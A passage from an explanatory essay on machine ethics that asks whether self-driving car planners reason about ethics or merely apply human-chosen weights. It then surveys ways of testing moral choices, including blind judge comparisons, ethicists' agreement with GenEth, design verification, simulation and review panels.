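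### Whether these planners reason or apply weights

The Munich planner can reasonably be called an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, because one of its terms measures how unequally a path distributes risk and can change which path the car takes. The four-term research planner has no comparable term. Moor also expected an explicit agent to find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict, and the Munich planner does this only by adding up the terms that represent them.

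People supply the weights for that sum. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave them open and suggest that countries, cultures or individuals might choose different ones. The planner cannot judge whether a weight is fair, or account for something the formula omits, such as a patient in an ambulance that the car is blocking. It is therefore more accurately described as reliably applying ethical weights than as reasoning about ethics. Someone who thinks self-driving cars need only reliable execution could accept the planner as a better specification of safe driving.

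The description fits learned systems less well. Li and Okhrin's car learned to drive under a limit based on ethical weights, but it does not score every path before choosing one. Its behaviour may depart from the weights in situations unlike those it trained on.

### Testing a moral choice

Engineers can test brakes against an agreed standard, but no instrument can measure whether a car has given a cyclist a fair share of the risk. If the standard requires a car to stop from 50 km/h within 15 metres, engineers can measure the distance, and anyone who repeats the test should get a similar result.

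Some machine ethicists have proposed using human judges to test whether a machine acts ethically. In one version, a judge compares a machine's actions with a person's, without knowing which is which, and says which action is less moral. The machine passes if the judge picks the person's action more often. But people often behave badly, so a machine could pass without behaving well.

The Andersons instead asked five ethicists whether they agreed with GenEth's decisions. Agreement ranged from 75% to 100%, depending on the subject. The most disputed question was whether a health worker should accept a patient's decision about treatment or try to change the patient's mind. Brakes that met the standard in 75% of tests would be faulty, but 75% agreement doesn't necessarily mean that GenEth is faulty, because the ethicists may disagree with one another.

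Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz object that such tests examine only the decisions, not the reasoning behind them. They prefer verification, which means checking the machine's design to establish that its decisions will be predictable and justifiable. Winfield and colleagues strongly agree. Verification can show that a program follows its principle, but not that the principle is right. For example, an engineer could verify that the aggressive robot in the button game would always try to make the person lose.

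Engineers can still measure parts of a planner's moral performance, such as the accuracy of its risk estimates, although that can take a lot of driving. If a planner predicts one collision per million passes, it would take roughly 10 million passes to find out whether the true rate was twice as high. Simulation can provide an earlier check, but only if the simulated people behave like real ones.

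Engineers can also test for behaviour that nearly everyone would reject. They could change a simulated pedestrian's apparent age and check that the car takes the same path, as German law would require in an unavoidable crash. Or they could make a collision more dangerous for the cyclist and check that the car does not move closer. Such tests could detect the error in the responsibility formula even if people disagree about the ideal weights.

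Engineers can test some surgical choices against a better standard than they have for the taxis, because patients can state their priorities and cyclists have not told the taxi company theirs. In the earlier example of a tumour near a nerve, they could check in simulation whether the robot's cuts match the patient's priorities as the tissue moves.

For choices that affect the public, Winfield and colleagues suggest that a panel of users, ethicists, lawyers and civil society representatives should examine an ethical machine's rules or training cases. People would then review all the machine's ethical decisions during a probationary period. This might work for a care robot that makes a few such decisions a day. But a taxi that replans ten times a second makes 36,000 choices an hour, so reviewers could check only a sample, and someone would first have to decide which choices involved ethics.
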